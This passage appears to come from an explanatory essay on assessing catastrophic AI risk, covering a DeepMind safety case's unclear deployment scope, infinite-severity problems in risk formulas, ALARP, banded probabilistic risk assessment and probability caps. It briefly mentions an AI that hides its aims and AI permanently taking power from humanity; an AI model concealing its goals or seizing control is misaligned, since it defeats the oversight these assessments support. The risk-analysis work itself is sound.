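The safety case also covered "internal deployment" without explaining what that meant. The model might have served only DeepMind's researchers, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android, Chrome and Search. Barrett and colleagues applied the three factors that carmakers grade, rating severity as high, exposure as substantial under either reading, and controllability as uncertain, because an AI that hides its aims is hard to catch. They argue that this combination would call for the strictest assurance in a car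 or an aircraft.

Their rating is a best guess, since they had limited contact with DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had published it as research. The strictest standards are reasonable for a deployment decision but excessive for a research exercise. DeepMind could have settled much of this with one sentence on the document's purpose and another on who would use the model.

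### When severity has no limit

Multiplying probability by severity worked for the warehouse truck, because engineers could estimate both. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of such an outcome would appear to be infinite, even if its probability were negligible. The product is then infinite too:

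p × ∞ = ∞, for any p above zero

A one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-trillion chance come out as the same risk, so a safeguard that makes the catastrophe a million times less likely appears to achieve nothing. The formula can no longer show which of two options is safer, which is its main purpose.

Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today makes the severity finite but doesn't help much. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is eight deaths, and at one in a million it is 8,000. No test can establish which probability is right, so the result depends on what the assessor assumes. Britain's limit for industrial disasters is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. The regulator does not scale that limit in proportion to the number of deaths, but if someone did, human extinction would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion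 years, and nobody could produce evidence that it was.

Feakins and colleagues suggest the British ALARP principle, under which a developer could stop reducing the risk once the cost became grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This usefully directs attention to what the developer can still do, but it doesn't solve the problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The principle also applies only to risks below an upper limit, and society has not set one for this kind of harm.

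*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. For harms without a track record, assessors estimate likelihood and severity as bands, each covering about a factor of ten, instead of single numbers. They also break the path to the harm into steps and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For example, an assessor might put the chance of an AI-assisted attack between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the number of deaths it would cause between 10,000 and 100,000. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 10 deaths. A single figure of one death would hide this uncertainty, although a hundredfold range is hard to base a decision on.

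Using bands doesn't add knowledge about the risk, and two experts may choose different bands. Bands can also misrank risks, as risk matrices do. The written steps are more valuable than the final figure because a critic can point to the step that seems wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that an AI may fail in new ways while in use, so the estimate should allow for dangers nobody has listed.

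Another option is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes directly, without multiplying it by their severity. Regulators, for example, limit airliners to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, whether they carry 50 passengers or 500. With such a limit for extreme AI risks, we could still rank options sensibly even if the harm were infinite, since a lower probability would always be better. But it would be impossible to verify by testing that a system meets the limit. If a developer can't show that it does, the remaining choice is to withhold the access that would make the catastrophe possible. Stix and colleagues would reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.
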